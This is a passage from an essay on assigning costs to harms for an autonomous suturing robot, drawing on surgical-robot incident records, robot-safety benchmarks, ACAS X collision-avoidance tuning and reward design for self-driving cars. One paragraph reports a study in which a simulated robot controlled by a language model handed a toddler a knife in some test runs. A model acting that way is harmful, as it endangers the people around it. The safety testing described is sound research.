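Some reports appear in more than one row. If designers prioritized by total cost, they would work first on cutting and sealing tissue with electric current, where arcing burns patients. They would then work on keeping instruments intact and retrieving any fragments, and after that on preventing uncommanded movements. If the suturing robot only sews and its instruments carry no current, the first task does not apply and broken needles become the top priority.

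The ranking of malfunctions depends on how bad a conversion is compared with an injury. Surgical teams converted the operation in 62% of system-error reports but in fewer than 2% of arcing reports. If a conversion is more than about a fifth as bad as an injury, system errors are the worst malfunction per report. If it is more than about half as bad, they are also the worst in total. Designers could therefore ask patients and surgeons a yes-or-no question about conversions and injuries instead of surveying them about every malfunction.

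The differences between the lower rows are unreliable because they rest on so few deaths. Two deaths from unintended operation are compatible with a long-run average of 0.2 to 7 deaths over the same number of procedures, so the total cost in that row could be between about 5 and 12. The row also combines uncommanded movements with instruments that the robot failed to recognise, so its average is a poor estimate of the cost of an arm moving by itself while holding a needle.

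The records show no deaths from arcing, but it may still have killed patients. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026), a review of lawsuits, includes a settled American claim which alleged that arcing injured a patient's bowel during robotic surgery, and the patient died.

More seriously, the table leaves out most of the recorded harm. Only 443 of the 1,391 injuries and 5 of the 144 deaths involved any reported malfunction. In the 86 death reports that the researchers read, half of the deaths were attributed to the inherent risks of surgery and six to mistakes by surgeons or staff, such as accidentally cutting an artery. A robot that sews on its own takes over some of the surgeon's work, so it could make some of the same mistakes. A ranking based on malfunctions alone would leave out a cut artery, which is probably the outcome that matters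 most for this robot.

### Errors in the records

Many malfunctions never reach the database. The reports give a malfunction rate of 0.46% of procedures, whereas hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3%, about six times as high. If the unreported malfunctions were all harmless, malfunctions would be about six times as frequent as the reports imply, and the average cost of each would be about a sixth of the figure in the table. These two errors would cancel when designers multiply frequency by cost. But a controller deciding whether to continue after a malfunction needs the cost of a single event, and that figure would be about six times too high.

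The errors no longer cancel if injuries are missing from the records too. The reported rate of injuries and deaths was 0.08% of procedures, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%. Many complications are unrelated to the device, so this comparison exaggerates how many injuries are missing by an unknown amount.

The labels are also unreliable. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 160 reports that described an injury but were labeled "malfunction" or "other". The counts by label already add up to 10,624, so the 1,391 injuries don't seem to include these. Adding them would raise the number of injuries by only 12%, but it could change the ranking, which uses the original labels. In the extreme case, if all 160 came from unintended operation, that row would have 212 injuries instead of 52 and a higher total cost than arcing.

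Even a correctly labelled report may not show which event caused the harm. In one case, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error it could not recover from. The team had too little training to handle the error, and the surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of switching to another surgical method. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. An analyst could assign the cost of the injury to the failed part, the system error or the surgeon's decision, but assigning the full cost to each would count it three times. The type of surgery was missing from 46% of the reports.

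The number of procedures is also uncertain. For 2004 to 2009, Alemzadeh and colleagues had to estimate it by measuring the bars on graphs in the manufacturer's presentations. When sources disagreed, they used the larger procedure count, which makes their rates lower bounds. They had no direct count for heart, chest, head and neck surgery, so they subtracted the other specialties from the total, leaving about 75,000 of 1.74 million procedures. If the total were 2% too high, the remainder would be about 40,000, and the death rate in those specialties would be almost twice the published rate.

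Reporting habits changed too. The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013, a year of press coverage and official concern about surgical robots. The manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, mainly for broken instrument cables, and reports of broken instruments then rose suddenly. Such a change can make a type of malfunction look more frequent and less severe when the harm to patients has not changed.

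The robots have changed since 2013 as well. According to Keenan and colleagues, the latest da Vinci, released in 2024, lets surgeons feel the force on the tissue, which earlier models did not. That could prevent some injuries caused by pulling too hard, so older records might overstate how often these injuries happen now.

### Later studies of the database

Keenan and colleagues still describe the 2016 study as the most comprehensive source on adverse events in robotic surgery. Their own table of complication rates is less useful because they confuse shares of reports with rates per procedure. They also summarise an analysis of gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020, which found that faults were usually in the accessories rather than the robot itself and that most malfunctions had little effect on the operation.

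Reports on other kinds of robot have revealed different harms. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* (Kirchner, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined 265 events from 2017 to 2021 involving robots that help surgeons place screws in the spine. In 163 of them, at least one screw was in the wrong place. Of these, 25 led to a return to the operating theatre and 14 to nerve injury, while 113 had no recorded consequence. The 2016 study has no separate category for misplaced screws, and misplacement can happen without anything breaking. A suturing robot could likewise put a stitch in the wrong place while every part worked normally, so misplaced screws may be a better model for its failures than a list of broken instruments.

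Records can also help estimate the cost of minor events. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports about hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, of which 77 described an injury and 146 a delay. The average delay was 12 minutes for hardware failures and 19 minutes for software failures. Designers could multiply these times by the cost of a minute in the operating theatre, estimated from a choice experiment. The averages cover only delays that someone thought worth reporting, so they are probably too high for failures in general.

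Both studies quote the FDA's warning that "the incidence or prevalence of an event cannot be determined" from the database. Researchers without a count of procedures sometimes have to guess the number. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* covers 1,016 events involving magnetic rods that surgeons implant in children's spines. About 3,000 patients had received the rods by 2019, and the researchers assumed another 3,000 had since, which gave about one event for every six children. Assuming another 1,000 would have given about one for every four, and assuming another 6,000 would have given about one for every nine.

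Australia's database has the same gap. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* found 140 reports on joint-replacement robots from 2012 to 2025, 137 of them submitted by industry, but national procedure counts for only two financial years. Reports rose from 16 in 2024 to 48 in 2025. Without a count of procedures, we can't tell whether the robots became less safe or just more common.

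Newer software can sort reports faster, but it can't correct for bias in which reports were selected. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 labelled reports from 2013 to 2023 to develop a language-model classifier. Of these reports, 46% described harm to a patient, compared with 14% that had an injury or death label in the 2016 study. The newer dataset is almost certainly a selection, because the FDA received more than 5,000 reports about surgical robots in 2013 alone, so the higher percentage doesn't show that the robot had become three times as dangerous.

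Court payments are another kind of record, and they are already in money. Keenan and colleagues summarise 61 American malpractice cases involving robotic surgery, with damages from about $10,000 to $5 million and an average of $1.25 million. These amounts are poor measures of harm. Two patients died of sepsis from unnoticed bowel injuries after robotic hysterectomies, and the awards were $5 million and $1.2 million. A patient left with chronic pain after being badly positioned for surgery settled for $950,000. If the payments measured harm, the chronic pain would be about a fifth as bad as one death and four-fifths as bad as the other.

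### Safety tests built from injury reports

Robotics researchers have also begun to base safety tests on injury reports. A robot maker can't wait for its own accidents to accumulate, but hospitals already have records describing the many ways people get hurt. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, for example, tests whether AI models that might control robots can recognise these dangers.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started the first version of their benchmark with 338,265 injuries from 2023, recorded by a sample of about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments. A language model turned the reports into situations, along with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the action is to forget the guard. The model under test has to judge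 whether the action is undesirable. The benchmark also includes images and ethical dilemmas. The best agreement with human judgements was 84.3%, achieved by a model using a written set of rules that another model had generated.

Sermanet and colleagues adjusted the proportions of different injuries in their benchmark so that common ones would not dominate. This makes the benchmark more varied but discards information about how often each injury occurs, so designers can't use it to estimate risk.

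The second version is closer to cost elicitation because it includes severity. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, generated scenarios from the same source of hospital reports and asked five people to rate the likely injury in each. The severities therefore came from the raters' judgment rather than from the reports. Of the 319 scenarios they kept, 139 were rated severe, 142 moderate, 32 minor and 6 no injury. They removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much, which is reasonable for a test that needs correct answers, but designers setting costs would want to see those disagreements. "Severe" is also too broad a class for a controller that must choose between a serious burn and a death.

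In September 2025, the three leading models averaged 92.3% at identifying the likely type of injury from text, and 88.7% at judging whether it would be severe. They did worse when an action was involved, scoring at best 74% for judging how the action would change the danger and 66% for judging the severity of the injury afterwards. Two of the three were also less accurate on videos than on text, by 27 and 40 percentage points. A robot's controller has to judge actions from camera images, so the text scores are the least relevant to it.

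Newer models have improved on related tests. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It also introduces a test of whether a model enforces safety limits and asks people for clarification when it directs a robot. However, Google DeepMind's model card (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises ASIMOV and similar benchmarks for focusing on narrow judgements, such as whether to accept or refuse an instruction. Its own test also covers whether a robot should recover by itself or hand control to a person. A suturing robot would face this decision whenever something went wrong.

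A good score on written scenarios may not carry over to a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models from Anthropic on six everyday scenarios, first in text and then with each model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in text. With the simulated robot, they often misinterpreted their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A model that correctly identifies a knife as dangerous to a toddler can still fail to detect that a toddler is present. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these aren't rates to expect in ordinary use.

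### Outcomes with no record

Researchers could build a similar test for the suturing robot from the FDA's reports. It would include burns, fragments and lost video, because those have happened with robots under a surgeon's control, but it might omit the worst outcomes of a robot that sews by itself.

Like the suturing demonstrations, this much larger record may not include a rare event. If an event had a 1 in a million chance of happening in each procedure (an invented figure), there would be about a 17% chance that it never happened in 1.75 million procedures. If only one in six such events led to a report, the chance of finding none in the database would be about 75%.

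The recorded severities also reflect the surgeon's efforts to limit the damage. Unintended operation of instruments led to an injury in only 5% of reports, but a surgeon was at the controls and could often stop or switch to a non-robotic procedure. The same movement might injure far more patients if nobody were watching closely, so designers should not assume the 5% applies to a more autonomous robot.

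Statistical methods can help estimate how many types of event are missing from an accident record, but not how bad those events would be. For example, a database may have no entry for a surgical robot's arm locking while its needle is in a vessel wall. If designers treated the missing entry as a cost of zero, the robot would not be penalized for causing that outcome.

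## Building a cost function and checking the risks it accepts

After setting a cost for each event type, designers still need a rule for what the controller should do in states nobody has looked at. ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System that the FAA began developing in 2009, is a well-documented example. It advises pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers set costs for a handful of events, and a computer used them to work out the best advice in every modelled state, of which there may be as many as 10 million (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

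The older system, TCAS, uses hand-written rules. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. TCAS had instructed the other crew to descend, and its rules did not allow the reversal that would have prevented the collision. Engineers later changed the rules for that situation, but such changes are slow. One recent minor revision took nearly six years.

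### From a few costs to 10 million states

Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, begin with a simple cost for each encounter between two aircraft:

cost = C + λ × A

*C* is 1 if there is a near mid-air collision (the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) and 0 otherwise. *A* is 1 if the pilots get an alert and 0 otherwise. *λ* is the cost of an alert as a fraction of the cost of a near collision. ACAS X itself also has costs for strengthening an alert (telling pilots to climb or descend faster) and for reversing one. It assigns the same cost to every near collision, whether the aircraft miss by 90 feet or hit each other, and however many people are on board.

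The value of *λ* determines how much risk the system accepts. Suppose an alert would lower the chance of a near collision from *p* to *q*. The expected cost is *p* without the alert and *q* + *λ* with it, so the alert is worthwhile only if *p* − *q* is greater than *λ*. If *λ* is 0.01, the system alerts when an alert would lower the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Designers could ask pilots about this trade-off, much as in a standard gamble. The 2010 report suggests instead that designers choose the *λ* that gives the level of safety they want, because people may find it hard to think in relative costs.

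To spread these costs to every state, the computer uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. In an invented example, the difference in height between the aircraft is divided into blocks, and there is a near collision if both are in the same block at the final moment. Without an alert, an aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down one block with probability 0.2 each. After a "climb" alert, it rises one block with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.1. An alert costs 0.01. One step before the closest approach, the costs are:

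| Position | Cost of no alert | Cost of "climb" | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the other aircraft | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One block above | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two blocks above | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The computer moves back another step and uses the last column as the costs of the states that could come next. For an aircraft two blocks above, the expected cost of giving no alert is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. A "climb" alert would cost 0.01, so waiting is better. The figure of 0.002 follows from the costs of collisions and alerts and the probabilities of movement, so nobody had to judge how bad it is to be two blocks above another aircraft with two steps to go.

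This method accounts for every possible path without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that there are more paths than particles in the universe, yet the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The aircraft carries the resulting table, which is about 300 megabytes. Each second, the system estimates the aircraft's situation from its sensors. Because the sensors are imprecise, it uses several possible states and weights the costs of each by its probability.

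At 10 million states every 10 minutes, dynamic programming would take about 190 million years to process the suturing robot's 10²⁰ states. It is practical for ACAS X because a few variables, such as relative height, vertical speeds and time to closest approach, describe most of what matters. The robot's designers would need a similarly short description, or an approximation such as a neural network that estimates the costs of states outside its training data.

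The calculation also depends on the model of how things move. An early version of ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS for aircraft landing on parallel runways. The designers had not modeled such approaches, so the system treated aircraft flying normally side by side as a threat. Asking people more carefully about costs would not have revealed this error.

### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team adjusted the costs through nine versions in fifteen months. The team measured safety in millions of simulated encounters based on US radar data. To see how often the system would disturb normal flying, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had given alerts. Specialists examined the results, listed the behaviour they wanted to change, and adjusted the relevant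 costs. The team wanted the system to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of them were disruptive, telling pilots to climb or descend. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that increased with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Later versions replaced many of the disruptive alerts with milder ones, such as advice to level off, which pilots often intended to do anyway.

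The first version also reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The team increased the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost.

The team's main measure of safety was the risk ratio, the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for the final version of ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X also caused half as many near collisions as TCAS in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely.

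The paper's abstract and summary table give the fall in alerts as 59%, but its main text gives 50%. The 59% figure fits the other results better. Alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, so if those groups cover all the aircraft, the overall fall can't be less than 52%. Disruptive alerts fell by 28%. Strengthened alerts rose by 6%, because ACAS X tends to begin with the mildest alert that should work and strengthen it if necessary.

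These results are impressive, but they come from simulations run before the first planned flight test in August 2013, not from airline service. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published a technical standard for the airliner version in 2018.

TCAS provided an accepted benchmark, so the team could tune the costs without asking people to assign a numerical cost to a collision. A suturing robot has no such predecessor, and the nearest benchmark is a surgeon sewing by hand. Existing records are a poor guide to how often surgeons cause rare injuries.

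### Costs hidden in weights and limits

Tuning by computer does not remove the need to compare harms. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, tuned a special version of ACAS X for parallel runways. The system had 46 adjustable parameters, and Smith selected the five that seemed to matter most, including the cost of an alert. A program tested 120 combinations on 100,000 simulated encounters each, looking for the lowest value of

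0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate

Without any avoidance system, 1,429 of the encounters led to a near collision. The best combination left 2 of these, compared with 7 for TCAS. It also reduced the nuisance alert rate (the share of harmless encounters in which the system gives an alert) from 36% to 13%.

Under this formula, one near collision is as bad as about 1,300 unnecessary alerts, even though the ratio of the weights is 19 to 1. This is because the two rates have different denominators. One near collision changes the risk ratio by 1/1,429, while one unnecessary alert changes the nuisance alert rate by 1/98,571. If the test set had contained a tenth as many near collisions, the same weights would have made each one as bad as about 13,000 alerts.

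Smith chose the weights by trying several pairs and checking the results against a subjective ranking, and treated eliciting people's preferences as outside the scope of the study. That was reasonable for a demonstration of automated tuning. In a finished system, it would be better to convert the weights into a number of alerts per near collision and ask pilots and safety specialists whether they agree with it, because that number is much easier to judge than a weight of 0.95.

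A rule outside the cost function can also override it. The two remaining near collisions in Smith's tests happened below about 1,000 feet, where both TCAS and ACAS X suppress alerts. Smith considered the missed alerts acceptable because the aircraft had enough separation until they descended below that height.

In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington at a height of about 300 feet, killing 67 people. At that height, a system with such a limit doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend, however high a cost its designers put on a collision. Removing the limit might not make flying safer, since an aircraft about to land has little room to descend and a false alert could be dangerous. But the limit rests on a judgement that alerts near the ground do more harm than good, and designers should examine that judgement as carefully as any cost.

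### Working back from costs to accepted risk

Designers without a benchmark can still find out which risks their cost function accepts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of checks for the reward functions that researchers use to train self-driving cars. One check reverses the standard gamble by calculating the indifference point from the rewards.

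The check compares a car that stays parked, a car that reaches its destination, and a car that crashes halfway there. Let *G* be the total reward for each and *p* the probability of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips for each crash:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crashes)] / [G(arrives) − G(parked)]

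The crashed car also covers half a trip, so if a full trip is *d* kilometres long,

kilometres per crash = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × d

Suppose a car gets 0 for staying parked, +10 for arriving and −1,000 for crashing, and that each trip is 10 km long (all invented figures). The accepted rate is then 1,000/10 = 100 successful trips per crash, or about one crash every 1,000 km. At that rate, someone who drove 15,000 km a year would crash about every three and a half weeks. If the designers wanted to accept only one crash per 500,000 km, they would need a penalty of about −500,000.

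Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers and could apply this test to nine reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to the car that crashed halfway than to the car that stayed parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly, but even the strictest of the nine accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver is estimated to.

The comparison is rough because the estimates for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count every bump, and because one of the nine functions came from a racing video game. These differences are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap for the strictest function. The result also depends on the value assigned to staying parked. That value is lower if a passenger urgently needs to reach a hospital, and a higher risk of crashing may then be acceptable.

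Researchers also have a practical reason for using small penalties. A car crashes often when it starts learning, and with a realistic penalty it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better controller, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward function should reflect how bad a crash is, regardless of how well the car drives.

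### Why the scores go wrong

Part of the problem is that designers often reward behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of rewarding good outcomes. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly did this, for instance by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalizing them for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Rewarding a car for every kilometre towards the destination can also go wrong. A service that always drops passengers halfway would score as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start, although most people would prefer the second service.

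Small costs that build up over time can have a similar effect. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. The car may score better by crashing than by waiting, because the penalties for delay eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. The suturing robot could have the same problem. If waiting for the surgeon cost 0.01 per second and tearing the tissue cost 2 (invented figures), a 200-second wait would cost as much as a tear. Designers should therefore compare the total costs of whole operations, including long, uneventful ones.

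Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had used trial and error, adjusting the function until the car behaved acceptably. A function tuned this way may suit the test situations and fail elsewhere. The ACAS X team also used trial and error, but this criticism applies less strongly to its work because it tested each version on a very large number of encounters and judged it by measures of safety and disruption that were separate from the cost function. Knox and colleagues also accept changes that reflect a better understanding of what people want, and the new term for disruptive alerts seems to be one of these.

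They suggest valuing every outcome in money, so that designers can use existing values for deaths and other harms instead of inventing weights. For example, if a 10 km trip were worth $2 more than staying at home and an average crash cost $100,000 (invented figures), the function would accept one crash per 500,000 km. People could still dispute both amounts, but at least the amounts would be explicit.

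For the suturing robot, handing the needle to the surgeon is the equivalent of staying parked. Suppose the costs are 0 for a completed stitch, 1 for a handover and 1,000 for a cut artery. The robot should then continue whenever the chance of cutting an artery is below 1 in 1,000. If surgeons had said they would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of cutting an artery to avoid a handover, the cost of a cut artery would have to be 100,000. This check works best with answers that the designers did not use to set the costs, since otherwise it may only confirm their arithmetic.

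### Newer reward functions

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer reward functions, but a few published examples suggest the problem remains. The table below includes functions from *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). The last column applies the indifference formula to the rewards for arriving and crashing, with a reward of 0 for staying parked.

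| Reward function | Arriving | Crashing | Crashes accepted per 100 safe arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* | +10 | −5 | 200 |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | +100 | −50 | 200 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, crash with a vehicle | +25 | −10 | 250 |
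| The same function, crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | +25 | −15 | 167 |

On these rewards alone, all three functions accept more crashes than safe arrivals. We can't tell from the table how often the trained cars would crash, because the functions also contain terms for things such as speed, progress or smoothness, which could change the totals in either direction, and the cars may have safeguards outside the reward function. The comparisons between harms are still hard to defend. The last function penalizes hitting a pedestrian only 1.5 times as much as hitting a vehicle, and the same amount as driving off the road.

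A much larger collision penalty may not be enough. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives −3,000 as an example, but its function also assigns a score to every step without a collision. If a car earned a hypothetical 1 point per step, it would offset the penalty for a crash in 3,000 steps. Some functions in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) include a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car could also collect.

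Abouelazm and colleagues criticize the common practice of giving every collision the same penalty, which treats a minor bump like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative they describe makes the penalty proportional to the square of the speed plus 0.5, so doubling the speed almost quadruples the penalty. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term based on the positions and movements of nearby vehicles, which penalizes dangerous driving before a collision happens. This may help a car learn, but it can also count the same harm twice if the function penalizes the collision separately. With either change, the crash rate the function accepts still depends on how large the penalty is relative to the reward for completing a trip, so designers need to check that balance too.

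### How large a penalty has to be

A large enough penalty for failure can guarantee that the best controller avoids failure altogether. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for machines whose actions have predictable results and which start in a safe state, meaning one from which they can avoid failure for ever. A car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a wall is already in an unsafe state, because no action can prevent the crash. The proof also requires that once a machine leaves the safe states, it fails within a known maximum number of steps.

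The penalty has to outweigh whatever the machine could gain by leaving the safe states. Most learning methods also discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor *γ* for every step of delay. If failure comes *T* steps after the machine leaves the safe states, the requirement is roughly

penalty > gain / γᵀ

For example, suppose the gain is 10 and *γ* is 0.9. The penalty must be more than 82 if failure comes after 20 steps, and more than 1,940 if it comes after 50. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the earlier of two failures when one causes the other. For the suturing robot, it would be better to apply the penalty when the needle enters the artery than when the patient's blood pressure falls.

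The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay in orbit without crashing into the planet or drifting out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching the right position at rest, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near that position at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111. When they instead subtracted reward for moving fast and using the thruster, the penalty had to be about 136. Adding a harmless-looking term to speed up learning may therefore make a previously adequate penalty too small.

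A penalty above the required level does no harm in theory, because the best controller never incurs it, but a huge penalty can make learning harder in practice. The proof does not cover neural-network controllers, which many modern robots use, because a network's estimate for a safe state can affect its estimate for a nearby unsafe one.

A more basic limitation is that a penalty may not produce the amount of risk that designers want to allow. Surgery and driving always involve some risk, so designers have to decide how much to accept. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a machine chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 point but leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designers are willing to let the machine choose the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best controller always takes the risky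 action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, including always failing.

Real systems usually behave less abruptly. ACAS X handles many kinds of encounter, and a small change in the cost of an alert affects only those in which the decision was close. Its designers can therefore adjust the average risk fairly smoothly. But setting the cost does not guarantee a particular level of risk, so they still have to measure the risk in simulation.

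### Hard limits and strict priorities

A hard constraint limits risk directly. Designers could require the suturing robot to keep the chance of cutting an artery below 1 in 100,000 per operation and to minimize all other costs within that limit. This is attractive when people disagree about how bad a cut artery is but can agree on a limit. Aircraft regulators already use such limits.

The disadvantage is that the robot gains nothing by reducing the risk further below the limit. Suppose one controller has a risk of 0.9 in 100,000 and another has a risk of 0.1 in 100,000 but takes a second longer. The constraint allows both, so the robot would use the riskier one to save a second. A constraint also gives no guidance when every option breaks it. If the patient is already bleeding heavily, the robot or surgeon still has to choose the least bad action, and can use costs to rank the options.

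Designers can also forbid an action, as the ACAS X team did by giving a second reversal an infinite cost. This stopped the rapid changes of advice, which would have confused pilots and did not always separate the aircraft. However, it also rules out a second reversal when nothing else would prevent a collision. The Überlingen collision showed the danger of forbidding a reversal that turns out to be necessary. A large finite cost would still make repeated reversals rare but allow a second reversal when the risk of collision was high enough. The argument for a complete ban is that the system may misestimate that risk and pilots may not be able to follow a third instruction in time.

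Strict priority orders go further than a single ban. Designers rank their aims, and the controller considers a lower aim only when its options are equally good on every higher one. For example, a suturing robot might put the patient's survival first, avoiding other injuries second and saving time third. Designers then don't have to decide how many minutes of surgery are as bad as a death. This amounts to giving the higher aim infinite weight, and many people find it a natural way to think about safety.

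Two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so if ACAS X put preventing collisions strictly first, it would give an alert whenever that reduced the calculated risk at all, even by one in a billion. Pilots would get alerts constantly. Smith warns that pilots who receive too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the system and ignore the necessary ones, so the strict priority could lead to more collisions.

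Designers can avoid this by treating small differences in risk as ties, but a controller that then compares options in pairs could cycle between them without settling on one. Suppose it ignores differences of less than 1 in 1,000, and three options have collision risks of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6 in 1,000, with the riskier options being less disruptive. The second beats the first and the third beats the second because they are less disruptive, but the first beats the third because it is safer by more than 1 in 1,000. It is better to find the lowest available risk, keep every option within 1 in 1,000 of it, and choose the least disruptive of those, which here is the second.

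The tolerance also has to apply to the whole operation. If a robot made 100 decisions and accepted an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury each time, the extra risk would add up to about 9.5%. Designers who use a priority order therefore still have to ask people how much extra risk they would accept to save time or avoid an interruption.

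## Putting a cost on outcomes nobody has described

Costs, limits and priority orders work only for outcomes that designers have described. Surveys can't elicit costs for undescribed outcomes, because a standard gamble starts with a description of the injury. Yet people seem to have attitudes to outcomes they can't describe. For example, a patient may refuse a new drug because it could have effects that nobody knows about yet, and economists have tried to measure that worry.

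The usual theory of choice does not allow for outcomes nobody has described. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, a decision-maker starts with a complete list of states of the world, each detailed enough to determine the result of every action. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018) gives the example of an oil trader who can think of only two relevant states, peace and war in the Middle East. The trader expects a price between $70 and $115 a barrel in peace, and between $85 and $130 in war. Neither state determines what an oil investment will earn, so the list is incomplete, and the trader knows this.

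*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) explains why we can't just add an outcome called "anything else" and treat it like the others. The standard theory works out values from choices among all possible prospects, including getting the same outcome in every state. People would therefore have to say how much they would like to receive "anything else" for certain, even in states where nothing new had happened and there was nothing to receive. The theory also fixes the list of states in advance, so it can't show how beliefs should change when someone discovers a new outcome.

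### None of the above

Karni and Vierø add a residual outcome, *x*, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown outcome, many, or none. A state specifies what each available action would lead to. In their example, two drugs for the same condition can each succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has described, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 states.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
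|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | success | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | success | failure | *x* |
| Drug 2 | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | *x* |

The first four states contain only known outcomes, and the other five involve *x*. Economists infer values from bets, which must be possible to settle. A promise to deliver "whatever new effect turns up" can be kept in states 5 to 9, where a new effect has appeared. In states 1 to 4 there is nothing to deliver. Karni and Vierø therefore allow *x* as a prize only in the last five states.

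That is enough to give *x* a cost, using a conditional form of the standard gamble. The makers of the suturing robot could ask a patient, "If the robot does something to you that isn't on our list, would you accept whatever it is, or exchange it for a gamble between death and normal health?" The patient has to answer before anyone knows what happened. If death costs 1 and normal health costs 0, a patient who is indifferent between the two options when the gamble carries a 5% chance of death has given *x* a cost of 0.05.

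Karni and Vierø prove that anyone whose preferences meet seven conditions will choose as if they were using a simple formula. In terms of costs (the original uses utilities), it is

expected cost = p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ + pₓcₓ

Here *pₓ* is the probability that the action leads to an undescribed outcome *x*, and *cₓ* is the cost of *x*. Most of the conditions are standard. The most important new one is that a person's ranking of *x* against known outcomes must not depend on what would happen in the states where *x* doesn't occur. Otherwise *cₓ* could differ between actions.

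People's choices can reveal that they have *x* in mind. Suppose drug 1 has been used for years, and drug 2 is new but did better in trials. A patient might bet that drug 2 is more likely to succeed but still take drug 1. If the patient considered only success and failure, these choices would contradict each other. Karni and Vierø take this pattern as a sign that the patient is allowing for an outcome nobody has described. The same pattern would be harder to interpret in a surgeon. A surgeon who expects a new robot to sew better but keeps using the old one may fear the unknown, or may not want to retrain.

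### Beliefs after a discovery

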